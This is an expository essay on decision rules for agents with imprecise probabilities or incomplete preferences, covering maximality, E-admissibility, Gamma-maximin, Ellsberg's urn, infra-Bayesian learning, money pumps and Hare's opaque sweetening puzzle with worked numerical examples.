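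Each condition is needed for maximality and E-admissibility to agree. Without mixtures on the menu, they disagree about h. Without convexity, they can disagree even when mixtures are available. Suppose an agent is sure that the chance of heads is either exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.7, and can choose f, g, any mixture of the two, or 2.1 units for sure. E-admissibility excludes the sure payment because it is never best, since at each chance one of the bets is worth 2.8. Maximality permits it because no mixture of f and g beats it at both chances. Any mixture's two expected values add up to 4, and they would have to add up to more than 4.2 to beat the sure payment both times.

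If the agent also allowed every chance between 0.3 and 0.7, the sure payment would be best at 0.5, so both rules would permit it. Maximality always permits the same options for these two agents, because their buying and selling prices are the same.

The third condition is that the credal set is closed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that the rules still agree if the set is open (it contains none of its boundary) and the menu consists of mixtures of finitely many options. Their counterexample is a set with part of its boundary missing. There are three states and three options:

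- 0.2 for sure;
- 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise;
- a gamble that pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states.

Under the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), all three options are worth 0.2. The credal set excludes this distribution and the stretch of edge on one side of it, but includes the stretch on the other side. As a result, the gamble is not best under any distribution in the set, but no mixture of the other two options beats it under all of them.

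If the agent adds the one missing distribution to the set, the gamble ties for best and becomes E-admissible, while its status under maximality does not change. This proves that E-admissibility cannot be reduced to comparisons between pairs of options, even for an agent who can randomise freely, though probably nobody's beliefs are definite enough for the difference to matter in practice.

### What one has to assume to get each rule

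The rules so far start from a credal set, whereas *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) starts from the choices and works back. A choice function assigns to every finite menu the options that the agent does not reject. The agent rejects X when it is convinced that another option on the menu is better, meaning that it would pay some positive price to swap X for that option. The agent need not know which option that is or what the price is.

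De Bock calls a choice function Archimedean if it meets a few basic conditions. Choices must depend only on the differences between the options' payoffs, a gamble that is sure to gain must be better than nothing, and adding together or scaling up good gambles must give a good gamble. There is also a continuity condition, which De Bock admits is the least intuitive of the set: roughly, if a gamble is better than nothing, it remains so after some small charge. These conditions do not yet yield either rule. Two further axioms separate them:

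- Binarity: the agent permits X on a menu exactly when it would permit X in a straight choice against each alternative.
- Mixing: if the agent rejects X when mixtures of the alternatives are on the menu, it also rejects X when those mixtures are absent.

An Archimedean choice function that satisfies binarity is the maximality rule for some set of distributions, and one that satisfies mixing is the E-admissibility rule for some such set. A function that satisfies both maximises expected utility under a single distribution. An agent who has imprecise beliefs and accepts the basic conditions must therefore give up either binarity or mixing.

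The agent would permit h against f alone and against g alone, so binarity requires permitting h when both are available. But the agent would reject h if the half-half mixture were on the menu, so mixing requires rejecting h even when the mixture is missing. De Bock proves more generally that, for any set with more than one distribution, there is a finite menu on which the rules permit different options.

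### Levi's case against Walley

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues that maximality throws away information. Suppose someone has no idea how likely an event is, so every probability from 0 to 1 is in the credal set. One gamble pays $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, with dollars standing for utility. A second pays $55 if the event doesn't happen and loses $45 if it does. The third option is to do nothing. Whatever the probability, one of the gambles has an expected value of at least $5, so doing nothing is never best.

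If both gambles pay $10 less in every outcome, so that they win $45 or lose $55, doing nothing is best whenever the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility therefore permits doing nothing in this second case, although it excludes it in the first. Maximality permits all three options in both cases, because no option is better than another under every distribution in either case. Levi thinks that the extra $10 should be able to make a difference, and that a rule based only on pairwise rankings cannot account for it.

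Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe the credal set as a committee of experts. An option is E-admissible if at least one expert considers it the best. It is maximal if, for each rival, at least one expert considers it at least as good, though the expert may differ from rival to rival. In the coin example, every expert advises against h, and they disagree only about whether to take f or g.

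Levi considers that enough to reject h. He argues that just as one shouldn't believe a claim one has ruled out, one shouldn't judge an option acceptable if one has ruled out its being best.

A defender of maximality can reply that the agent doesn't prefer anything on the menu to h. Excluding h also means that the agent may choose it when the only alternative is f, and when the only alternative is g, but not when both are available. This violates a standard consistency condition, property γ, under which an option that is acceptable on each of several menus is also acceptable on the menu that combines them. Levi accepts the violation. He thinks the condition makes sense for agents who can rank all their options, which an agent with indeterminate probabilities can't do.

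Maximality has a violation of its own, which is another form of insensitivity to sweetening. When the options are f and h, it permits both. If we add a third option, f plus a bonus of 0.1, it excludes f but still permits h, although the agent treated f and h alike before. Any rule that respects preferential gaps will behave similarly.

According to Levi, Walley's main answer is that one may reasonably assume that mixtures are always available, in which case the two rules coincide. Levi thinks menus containing every mixture are the exception. If every mixture were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options, and the theory of revealed preference, which is built on such choices, would have nothing to apply to.

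Levi is right that we can't assume the mixture is available. But if the agent has no way of randomising, the mixture is no reason to reject h, since the agent can't choose it. Levi's case then has to rest on the principle that an acceptable option must be best under some distribution.

Teddy Seidenfeld gave a different reason to accept that principle, and *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2021) develops it. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments whose value depends only on the patient's condition. The doctor shouldn't pay anything to let the weather at the South Pole decide, since it has nothing to do with the patient. E-admissibility never permits this, because under every distribution that treats the weather and the patient's condition as independent, the better treatment has a higher expected value than paying to let the weather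 choose.

Maximality can permit it. Suppose the agent with the bent coin thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that it is snowing at the South Pole, and can pay 0.1 to receive f if it is and g if it isn't. This arrangement, like h, is worth 1.9 under every distribution, and maximality permits it for the same reason. De Bock and de Cooman show that Seidenfeld's requirement has very strong consequences, which might be used to argue for the mixing axiom and hence for E-admissibility.

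The example is less decisive than it looks, because the agent is paying for protection against the coin's unknown bias rather than for information. By leaving the choice to the weather, it exchanges a bet that may be worth as little as 1.2 for something worth 1.9 whatever the bias, and a cautious agent would understandably pay for that.

The strength of Levi's case depends partly on how one reads the credal set. If the set lists candidates for the agent's exact degree of belief, the agent knows that some other option is better than h given its own beliefs, but not which one, so permitting h is hard to defend. If the set only summarises buying and selling prices, there is no hidden fact about which option is better, and h has no known defect. Levi rejects the first reading. He holds that the probabilities are indeterminate and that the agent may use any distribution it has not ruled out. He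 therefore needs his principle as a separate premise, and a follower of Walley need not accept it.

The disagreement matters most when the agent applies a second test to whatever the first rule permits. Both Levi and Walley allow the agent to pick the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Walley would apply this test to the maximal options and so choose h, which guarantees 1.9. Levi would apply it only to the E-admissible options, f and g, each of which may be worth only 1.2. Yet if only f and h were available, Levi's agent would take h. So adding g, which the agent doesn't prefer to either f or h, makes it abandon h and perhaps take f. Levi regards this as a legitimate result of having no overall ranking, and he doesn't insist that agents use the second test.

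### When the rules permit too much

E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options in a choice between two, but E-admissibility can be stricter when there are three or more. Both rules permit many options when beliefs are very imprecise. For example, if the agent knows nothing about the coin, maximality excludes an option only if a single alternative pays more on both heads and tails.

What the three rules permit also depends heavily on the exact boundary of the credal set. Suppose that the agent must choose between a sure payment and f, which is worth between 1.2 and 2.8. If the payment is 1.19, all three rules require f. If it is 1.21, all three permit either option, and they still do if it rises to 2.79. Widening the credal set slightly can also turn a requirement into a free choice. If the agent decides that the chance of heads might be as low as 0.29, rather than 0.3, f might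 be worth only 1.16, and the agent may then take the 1.19.

This objection became prominent in 2026 in a debate about cluelessness, the worry that nobody can tell which actions will do more good in the long run. Anthony DiGiovanni had argued that people who want to benefit everyone impartially cannot tell this, because their beliefs must allow for possibilities they have not thought of. If those beliefs are very imprecise, maximality permits almost any course of action. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, invited critical essays on the argument and offered up to $50,000 for one decisive enough to move the debate.

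According to *Results*, the announcement of the winners, Magnus Vinding shared second place with an essay that attacked maximality. In the announcement, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, one of the judges, described the essay's objections as strong and singled out the rule's sensitivity to outliers and to small updates. Vinding proposes that one option can be more justified than another by degrees, and explores comparing the midpoints of their ranges of expected utility. On this approach f, with a midpoint of 2, is far better than a sure 1.21.

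One can defend maximality by denying that the middle of a range has any special significance. A credal set contains the distributions that the agent has not ruled out, without ranking them by plausibility or giving more weight to a larger share of the set. If the agent has views of that kind, it should add them to its beliefs. Otherwise, a rule that relies on such views adds assumptions that the agent doesn't hold. In the coin example, comparing midpoints gives the same results as assuming that the chance of heads is exactly 0.5, which the agent declined to assume.

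When there are more than two states, adding the same prize to two options can also reverse their ranking by midpoint. Suppose that there are three states and the agent has no idea which is likely. Option A pays 3 in the first state and nothing otherwise, so its expected utility could be anything from 0 to 3, with a midpoint of 1.5. Option B pays 1 for sure, so A has the higher midpoint. Now add a prize of 3 in the second state to both options. A's range is still 0 to 3, but B's now runs from 1 to 4, with a midpoint of 2.5, so B ranks higher. Maximality doesn't allow this reversal, because it depends only on the difference between the options, which the prize leaves unchanged.

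Jansen and colleagues narrow the choice in another way, by measuring how much of the credal set makes an option best. Against a sure payment of 1.21, f is best at every chance of heads above 0.3025, and the payment is best only between 0.3 and 0.3025. They also relax E-admissibility by degrees, permitting an option if the distributions that favour it over its different rivals are close enough together. Option h does well by this standard, since it is at least as good as f when the chance of heads is 0.475 and at least as good as g when it is 0.525. If the menu were f, g and a sure 1.3, maximality would also permit the 1.3, but a demanding version of the relaxed rule would exclude it, because the chances that support it against f and g are 0.325 and 0.675, which are much further apart.

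Unlike maximality, these measures distinguish a near miss from a hopeless option, but they depend on how one measures distance between distributions. Suppose the chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and that f is best above 0.5 and g below it. The range where f is best is longer (0.3 against 0.2), which favours f. If we instead describe the same beliefs by the odds of tails to heads, f is best from 0.25 to 1 and g from 1 to about 2.33, which favours g. The agent needs a reason to prefer one scale to the other, and its credal set does not provide one.

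Another winning essay in the competition depended on options like h, which the essay's critics and defenders called "nowhere-optimal". In *Results*, one judge doubted whether people can in practice distinguish such options from those that are uniquely best under some distribution, and whether agents with imprecise beliefs really have to prefer randomising. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, withheld the $50,000 prize and reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

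## Rules that rank every pair of options

An agent with imprecise beliefs can still compare every pair of options, but only if it gives up transitivity or independence. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proved in 1963 that if an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent, and meet a few milder conditions, the agent maximises expected utility under a single probability distribution. An agent that really uses several distributions can therefore satisfy at most two of the three axioms. Bewley's agent keeps transitivity and independence but gives up completeness. Most rules that keep completeness violate independence, and a few violate transitivity.

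### Worst cases, best cases and mixtures of the two

Γ-maximin ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the credal set and picks the highest (Γ is the statisticians' letter for the set of distributions). Γ-maximax ranks them by their highest expected utility. A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives each option the value

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

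where α, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's caution. All three rules give every option a number, so their rankings are complete and transitive.

Here are the values of the five options on the bent coin, whose chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Γ-maximin | Hurwicz, α = 0.75 | Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Γ-maximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
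| g | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| h | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| k | 3.9 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Γ-maximin picks h, while Γ-maximax picks f or g. The Hurwicz rule switches to h once α exceeds 0.5625. When α is 0.5, it compares the midpoints of the options' ranges.

If the credal set is closed, a Γ-maximax choice is always E-admissible, because it is best under the distribution that maximizes its expected value. A Γ-maximin choice is always maximal but may not be E-admissible; h is an example. Both rules take little computation. In *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021) solve one linear program per option for either rule, about half as many as interval dominance needs.

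Both rules usually pick a single option even when the agent knows nothing, and Troffaes contrasts them with the more permissive rules on this point. New information can then change which option is picked, instead of narrowing a set of acceptable options. If the agent learns that the chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52, f and g each have an expected value of at least 1.92, and Γ-maximin selects one of them instead of h.

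Γ-maximin violates independence because it can value a mixture of two equally good options above either one. It values f and g at 1.2 each, so the agent is indifferent between them. By independence, an even chance of f or g should then be as good as an even chance of g or g, which is just g. But the mixture of f and g has an expected utility of 2 under every distribution, so Γ-maximin values it at 2. The worst case for f is a 0.3 chance of heads, and the worst case for g is a 0.7 chance. These can't both be true, so in the mixture each option offsets the other's worst case.

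Γ-maximax violates independence in the opposite direction. It values f and g at 2.8 each and the mixture at 2, so the agent would give up as much as 0.8 to avoid the toss. The Hurwicz rule with α at 0.5 values all three at 2. With only two states, this rule never violates independence, because the midpoint of an option's range is its expected utility at a 0.5 chance of heads. With three states it can violate independence, as it did when adding the same prize to two options reversed their ranking by midpoint.

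### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard reason for tolerating such violations. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win a prize if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. Many of the same people would rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

No single distribution fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires black or yellow to be more probable than red or yellow, so black must be more probable than red. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a bet on yellow added to each, and by independence this addition should not change which bet is preferred.

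Γ-maximin fits both. If the prize is worth 1 unit, a bet on red is worth 1/3, while a bet on black could be worth as little as 0. A bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3, while a bet on red or yellow could be worth as little as 1/3.

The urn choices are weaker evidence for Γ-maximin than they look, since an agent with Bewley's preferences doesn't rank the two bets in either pair and may make the same choices without violating any axiom except completeness. But Bewley's rule doesn't explain why people so regularly choose the bet with the known chance. Inertia doesn't explain it either, because neither bet is the status quo. The regularity suggests that people care about security, though perhaps only when nothing else settles the choice.

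### The axioms behind Γ-maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, identified the preferences that Γ-maximin represents. The agent has a utility function u and a closed convex set C of distributions, and the value of an option f is the minimum of E_P(u(f)) over all P in C. The axioms include completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, which requires an option that is at least as good in every state to be at least as good overall. Two further axioms take the place of independence:

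- Certainty-independence: the agent prefers f to g if and only if it prefers a mixture of f and a constant option to the same mixture of g and that constant option.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

As long as the agent is not indifferent between everything, its preferences determine C uniquely.

Mixing an option with a constant provides no insurance, because the constant has the same value under every distribution. An even mixture of f and a sure 1 pays 2.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails. Its lowest expected utility is 1.1, halfway between f's lowest expected utility of 1.2 and the constant's value of 1.

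The usual defence of independence is that a mixture yields only one of its components, so the component the agent doesn't get shouldn't affect the value of the one it does. How convincing this is depends on when the agent randomises. If it tosses a fair coin after the bent coin has landed, it faces an even chance of 4 or 0 whichever way the bent coin fell, so its ignorance of the bias no longer matters. If it tosses the fair coin first, it ends up holding f or g and is exposed to the unknown bias it wanted to avoid. Gilboa and Schmeidler's mixtures are of the first kind, where a preference for mixing is easy to defend. Extending that preference to the second kind requires the further assumption that the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

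### Levi's tie-break

Levi allows security only as a tie-break among the E-admissible options. An option's security can be its lowest expected utility, its worst possible payoff, or another measure, and Levi lets the agent's values determine which.

If security means the lowest expected utility, Levi's rule and Γ-maximin always agree about a choice between two options. When one option is better under every distribution, both rules choose it, since its lowest expected utility is also higher. Otherwise both options are E-admissible, and Levi's rule compares their lowest expected utilities, as Γ-maximin does. An agent who follows Levi's rule can therefore make the typical choices with Ellsberg's urn.

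The two rules give different results on longer menus, since Levi's agent stops choosing h once f and g are both available. This violates property α, which says that an option acceptable on a menu remains acceptable when other options are removed. Here f is acceptable when all three options are available, but not when g is removed. The agent's choices between pairs look like a complete and transitive ranking, but they don't predict what it will choose from three options.

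Levi denies that the pairwise choices express a ranking. On his view, the agent turns to security once its beliefs can't narrow the choice any further, and this is not a pessimistic judgement about probabilities. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had instead proposed applying Γ-maximin to the whole menu, which satisfies property α. Levi objects that their agent must choose h from the three options, even though under every distribution at least one of f and g is better. A follower of Walley would find this objection no more compelling than Levi's original case for E-admissibility, since both rest on the same principle.

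### Keeping independence and giving up transitivity

Under Lehrer and Teper's justifiable preferences, an agent weakly prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y under at least one distribution. These preferences satisfy independence. The agent is indifferent between f, g and h. It strictly prefers X to Y only if X is better under every distribution, as f is better than k. Maximality uses the same test to rule options out, so an agent that avoids an option only when it strictly prefers an alternative may choose exactly what maximality permits.

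Bewley's agent does not rank the ticket on heads against a sure 0.5, whereas this agent is said to be indifferent between them. Calling the missing ranking indifference makes the preferences complete without changing anything the agent does.

Nakamura and Yanagita study a family of preferences that includes both these and Bewley's. Imagine that the agent has several selves, each with its own credal set. A self finds X at least as good as Y if all its distributions agree, and the agent does so if at least one self does. If ℙ is the collection of credal sets, then

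X ≽ Y exactly when ℙ contains a set P such that E_p(X) ≥ E_p(Y) for every p in P.

This family includes Bewley's rule, which has a single self, and justifiable preferences, which have a separate self for each distribution. All the preferences in the family satisfy independence.

Full transitivity would reduce the family to Bewley's rule, so Nakamura and Yanagita consider a weaker condition on sure payoffs. If a sure payoff x is at least as good as some option, and that option is at least as good as a sure payoff y, then x must be at least as good as y. Someone who violates this condition might find a gamble at least as good as $200 for sure but no better than $100 for sure.

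The bent coin shows how this condition interacts with completeness. Suppose the agent has two selves, each with a range for the chance of heads:

- If the ranges are 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7, the weak condition holds but completeness fails. Neither self can rank the ticket against a sure 0.5.
- If they are 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.7, completeness holds but the weak condition fails. The first self finds a sure 0.4 at least as good as the ticket, and the second finds the ticket at least as good as a sure 0.6.
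- If they are 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7, both conditions hold, and the agent ranks all options as if the chance of heads were exactly 0.5.

Nakamura and Yanagita prove that with only two states, any member of the family that satisfies both conditions maximises expected utility. With three or more states, preferences that don't maximise expected utility can also satisfy both conditions, but they are not fully transitive.

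### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism extends Γ-maximin to agents that learn while they act. Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy introduced it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). The standard proofs that a Bayesian learner will learn to predict well assume that one of its initial hypotheses about its environment is true. Appel and Kosoy argue that this assumption is unrealistic for an agent in the real world, because the agent can't compute a hypothesis that exactly describes a world containing itself and possibly more complex agents.

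A learner can make very bad predictions when none of its hypotheses is true. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which a learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The coin actually lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that just came up, but the coin then lands on the other side for a run twice as long.

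The same essay describes a bet in which a Bayesian loses money. Omega, a predictor, chooses which of two yes-no questions to ask, each equally likely to have either answer. The agent wins $1.10 if it bets correctly and loses $1 if it doesn't. The Bayesian assumes that Omega's choice doesn't depend on how the agent will bet, so the bet looks favourable. But Omega picks a question that the agent will get wrong whenever there is one, which happens three times in four, and the agent loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian allows for every way in which Omega might choose, and declines because any bet has a negative worst-case expectation. A Bayesian who suspected that Omega was predicting its bets could decline too, so the example counts against using a narrow set of hypotheses more than against precise probabilities. Infra-Bayesians would answer that any set an agent can actually use is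 too narrow.

Their remedy is to allow incomplete hypotheses. The hypothesis "every other bit is 0" leaves the remaining bits unspecified, and its credal set contains every distribution over sequences that fits it. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define a model M as a function that assigns a closed convex set M(a) of distributions over observations to each action a. The value of an action is its lowest expected reward over M(a), and the model's guarantee is the value of the best action. An agent's regret over T rounds is T times this guarantee minus its expected total reward in the worst environment that fits the model. The environment may pick a different distribution from the set each round, in response to what the agent has done.

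If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward approaches at least what it could have guaranteed had it known the model from the start. For problems with a suitable linear structure, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret need grow only about as fast as the square root of T, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret to roughly a tenth. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case and shows that several small generalisations of that case are NP-hard.

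An agent that learns also needs a way to update, and a credal set alone is not enough to keep it to its plans. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, while after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the best plan, judged by its worst case, is always to say "tails", which is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Naming the side that came up would be worth 1 and 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the agent conditions on this, each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to keep to the plan.

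The infra-Bayesian solution is to keep counting the value from outcomes that didn't happen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic object as a pair (λμ, b), which gives a reward function r the value λE_μ(r) + b. μ is a probability distribution, λ is the weight it still carries, and b is the value from branches that observation has ruled out. An infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and the agent uses the lowest value that any pair in the set gives. After heads, λ is 0.5 in both environments, while b is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The worst-case value is then 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads", as it was before the toss.

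Aryal and colleagues built a working agent of this kind for small problems and found that its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical learners. This shows that the method can be implemented, but the lower regret is to be expected because the agent is designed to maximise its worst-case performance.

### Money pumps against complete preferences

Giving up independence exposes an agent to a different money pump. Suppose a Γ-maximin agent has h, worth 1.9. It will pay 0.05 to exchange h for a fair toss between f and g, because the toss is worth 2. After the toss it holds either f or g, each worth only 1.2, and will pay another 0.05 to get h back. Whichever way the toss lands, the agent ends up with h and is 0.1 poorer. An agent that foresees the second exchange will refuse the first, but it then gets only 1.9 when a plan worth 1.95 was available. Γ-maximin agents sometimes turn down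 free information for a similar reason.

An agent that updates in the infra-Bayesian way escapes. If the toss gives it f, it still counts the value of g in the branch that didn't occur, and f and g together guarantee 2. Paying to return to h would lower the guarantee to 1.525, so the agent keeps f. But this choice depends on an outcome that can no longer happen, which conflicts with Gustafsson's premise that only the options still open should bear on a choice.

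Justifiable preferences can be pumped because they are not transitive. The agent may exchange a sure 0.6 for the ticket and then the ticket for a sure 0.4, since it is indifferent each time. It may also refuse, so this pump is non-forcing. The Γ-maximin agent, by contrast, strictly prefers each exchange in its pump when it is offered. Completing one's preferences therefore shifts the dispute to independence or transitivity, and the pump against Γ-maximin is more serious for an agent that considers each choice separately.

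## Gambles whose outcomes the agent cannot compare

The agent with the bent coin could rank every payoff but had no single probability for heads. An agent can also know the exact odds but be unable to rank the outcomes. The graduate, for example, has a preferential gap between law (L) and poetry (P), and she may have to choose between gambles that could lead to either career. An artificial agent might similarly face lotteries over running times it cannot rank.

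### The sweetened gamble

Hare (2010) raised a puzzle about such gambles in *Take the sugar*. A fair coin toss determines which of two prizes goes into which of two closed boxes. The right-hand box also gets a dollar. Suppose you prefer neither prize to the other, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't change that. May you take the left-hand box?

In the graduate's case, P+ is a poet's life with an extra dollar. She prefers L+ to L and P+ to P, but she can't rank either version of law against either version of poetry.

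| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | L | P |
| Swapped | P | L |
| Sweetened | P+ | L+ |

This is called opaque sweetening, because she can see which gamble carries the dollar but not which career will come with it.

*Stochastic dominance* requires the graduate to choose the sweetened gamble over the plain one. Under this principle, an agent must prefer G to G′ if, for every possible outcome X, G is at least as likely as G′ to yield something at least as good as X, and for some X it is more likely to do so. The principle is hard to dispute when the outcomes are amounts of money. A coin toss that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails is better than one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though it pays less on tails. Both of the graduate's gambles give her a 50% chance of something at least as good as L and a 50% chance of something at least as good as P, but only the sweetened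 gamble gives her any chance of something at least as good as L+ or P+.

*Statewise maximality* permits either gamble. Under this principle, an agent need not prefer G to G′ if there is no state in which it prefers G's outcome. The graduate has a gap between P+ and L if the coin lands heads, and between L+ and P if it lands tails. The principle is different from the maximality rule, and the two conflict when the agent's values are imprecise.

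Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, derives the contradiction in steps:

1. The plain and swapped gambles offer the same outcomes with the same chances, so she should be indifferent between them.
2. The sweetened gamble is better than the swapped one however the coin lands, so she should prefer it.
3. If she prefers the sweetened gamble to the swapped one, and is indifferent between the swapped and plain ones, she should prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.
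4. Statewise maximality says that she need not.

Defenders of statewise maximality have reason to reject the first step. The graduate knows that, however the coin landed, the plain gamble and the swapped one yield outcomes she cannot compare. On their view, she should therefore treat the gambles as incomparable too.

### What a set of utility functions requires

Suppose that a set of utility functions represents the graduate's preferences, and that an extra dollar adds 0.01 to the value of either career. Both gambles give each career the same chance, so the sweetened gamble is worth 0.01 more than the plain one under every function, however that function values law and poetry. Any rule that forbids an option when every function ranks the same alternative above it therefore forbids the plain gamble.

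Hare's preferred theory, prospectism, is such a rule. It permits an option only if it maximises expected utility under some way of completing the agent's preferences, which is E-admissibility applied to utilities instead of probabilities. With only two options, maximality gives the same result, while interval dominance permits the plain gamble.

Hare also described deferentialism, a theory that permits the plain gamble by letting the agent use a different utility function in each state. Two of the graduate's utility functions assign 10 to law, but the first assigns 50 to poetry and the second assigns 2. If she uses the second function for heads and the first for tails, the plain gamble is worth 10 on heads and 50 on tails, an average of 30. The sweetened gamble is worth 2.01 on heads and 10.01 on tails, an average of 6.01.

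This freedom has a serious drawback. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, considers someone who values both marbles and matchsticks and is offered a coin toss that wins 100 matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails. Deferentialism permits refusing, because the agent may give matchsticks almost no weight if the coin lands heads and almost all the weight if it lands tails. Yet only the number of matchsticks is at stake, and the agent's preferences about that are complete.

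Prospectism has an awkward feature of its own. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that it requires the sweetened option only when the odds are balanced. If the coin has a 50.1% chance of landing heads, the plain gamble is slightly more likely than the sweetened one to make the graduate a lawyer. Under the function that assigns 2 to poetry, this makes the plain gamble better by 0.006, so she may choose either. By contrast, if one coin toss settled her career and she only had to decide whether to accept an extra dollar, she should accept it whatever the odds.

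A prospectist can reply that this is to be expected with such a small sweetener. If law is worth 8 more than poetry, a slightly better chance of law is worth more than a dollar. But a prospectist who gives this reply concedes that a small sweetener rarely determines which option to choose outside examples with a fair coin.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

One argument for statewise maximality is that if the graduate knew how the coin had landed, she would have no preference between the results of the two gambles. This informed self has the same values and knows more, so it seems that she may share its lack of preference now.

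Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, answer that we can't adopt every attitude we know our informed selves will have. Suppose one gamble gives L+ on heads and L on tails, and another gives L on heads and L+ on tails. The graduate should be indifferent between them before she sees the coin, even though she knows she will prefer the result of one to that of the other once she sees it.

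Limiting deference to positive attitudes may not help, because "prefers one or the other" looks like a positive attitude, and the example applies to it too. Limiting deference to attitudes that settle what to choose also faces a counterexample. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. They know that their informed self will prefer one of the bets to not betting, but if the stakes are bad enough they should refuse both.

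None of this proves that the graduate is forbidden to defer to her informed self's lack of a preference, but anyone who thinks she may defer to it has to explain why this attitude is special.

### Caring only about outcomes

*Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield 2014) describes a donor who can give a bag of cash to either a meals programme or a school arts programme. Neither gift would be better than the other, and adding a small bonus to one of them would not make it better. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east. Must the donor go east and offer the traveller a lift?

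Schoenfield says the donor need not go east, because the donor knows that going east will not lead to a better outcome than going west. Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only because it helps us get what is valuable, so a theory that requires going east has an "expected-value fetish". Schoenfield compares such a theory to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale when neither is healthier than the other.

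Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends the opposite view, that stochastic dominance applies even when some outcomes are not comparable. Lederman notes that this weakens the charge of a fetish, because stochastic dominance requires going east without relying on expected value.

Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) also disputes Schoenfield's claim that ordinary expected utility theory never requires choosing an option known to be no better than an alternative. In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains a thousand dollars, and a closed box contains a million only if a reliable predictor predicted that you would take the closed box alone. Taking both boxes is certain to pay a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one. Evidential decision theory, a version of expected utility theory, still recommends taking only the closed box, because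 doing so is evidence that the million is there. Doody thinks this version may well be wrong, but its existence shows that Schoenfield's principle is part of only one of several conceptions of rationality.

Francis and Gustafsson ask what it means to care only about outcomes. It might mean adding up how much better or worse one gamble does than another in each state, weighted by probability, and counting a state as zero when the agent can't compare the two outcomes. It can't mean choosing the gamble more likely to give the better outcome, since it is sometimes reasonable to take a 40% chance of a large prize. The weighted sum supports statewise maximality, but it also supports a stricter principle, on which an agent *must* prefer a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better. Bales and colleagues endorse a close relative of this principle.

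The strict principle leads to a cycle. Here are three gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | L+ | P | L |
| G₂ | L | L+ | P |
| G₃ | P | L | L+ |

G₁ has a better outcome than G₂ in the first state, and the graduate cannot compare their outcomes in the other two, so she must prefer G₁ to G₂. Likewise, she must prefer G₂ to G₃ because of the second state, and G₃ to G₁ because of the third. Yet all three gambles offer a one-in-three chance of each outcome.

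The ordinary version of statewise maximality remains tenable, since it never requires the agent to prefer one gamble to another. But its defenders can no longer support it by counting incomparable outcomes as having a difference in value of zero.

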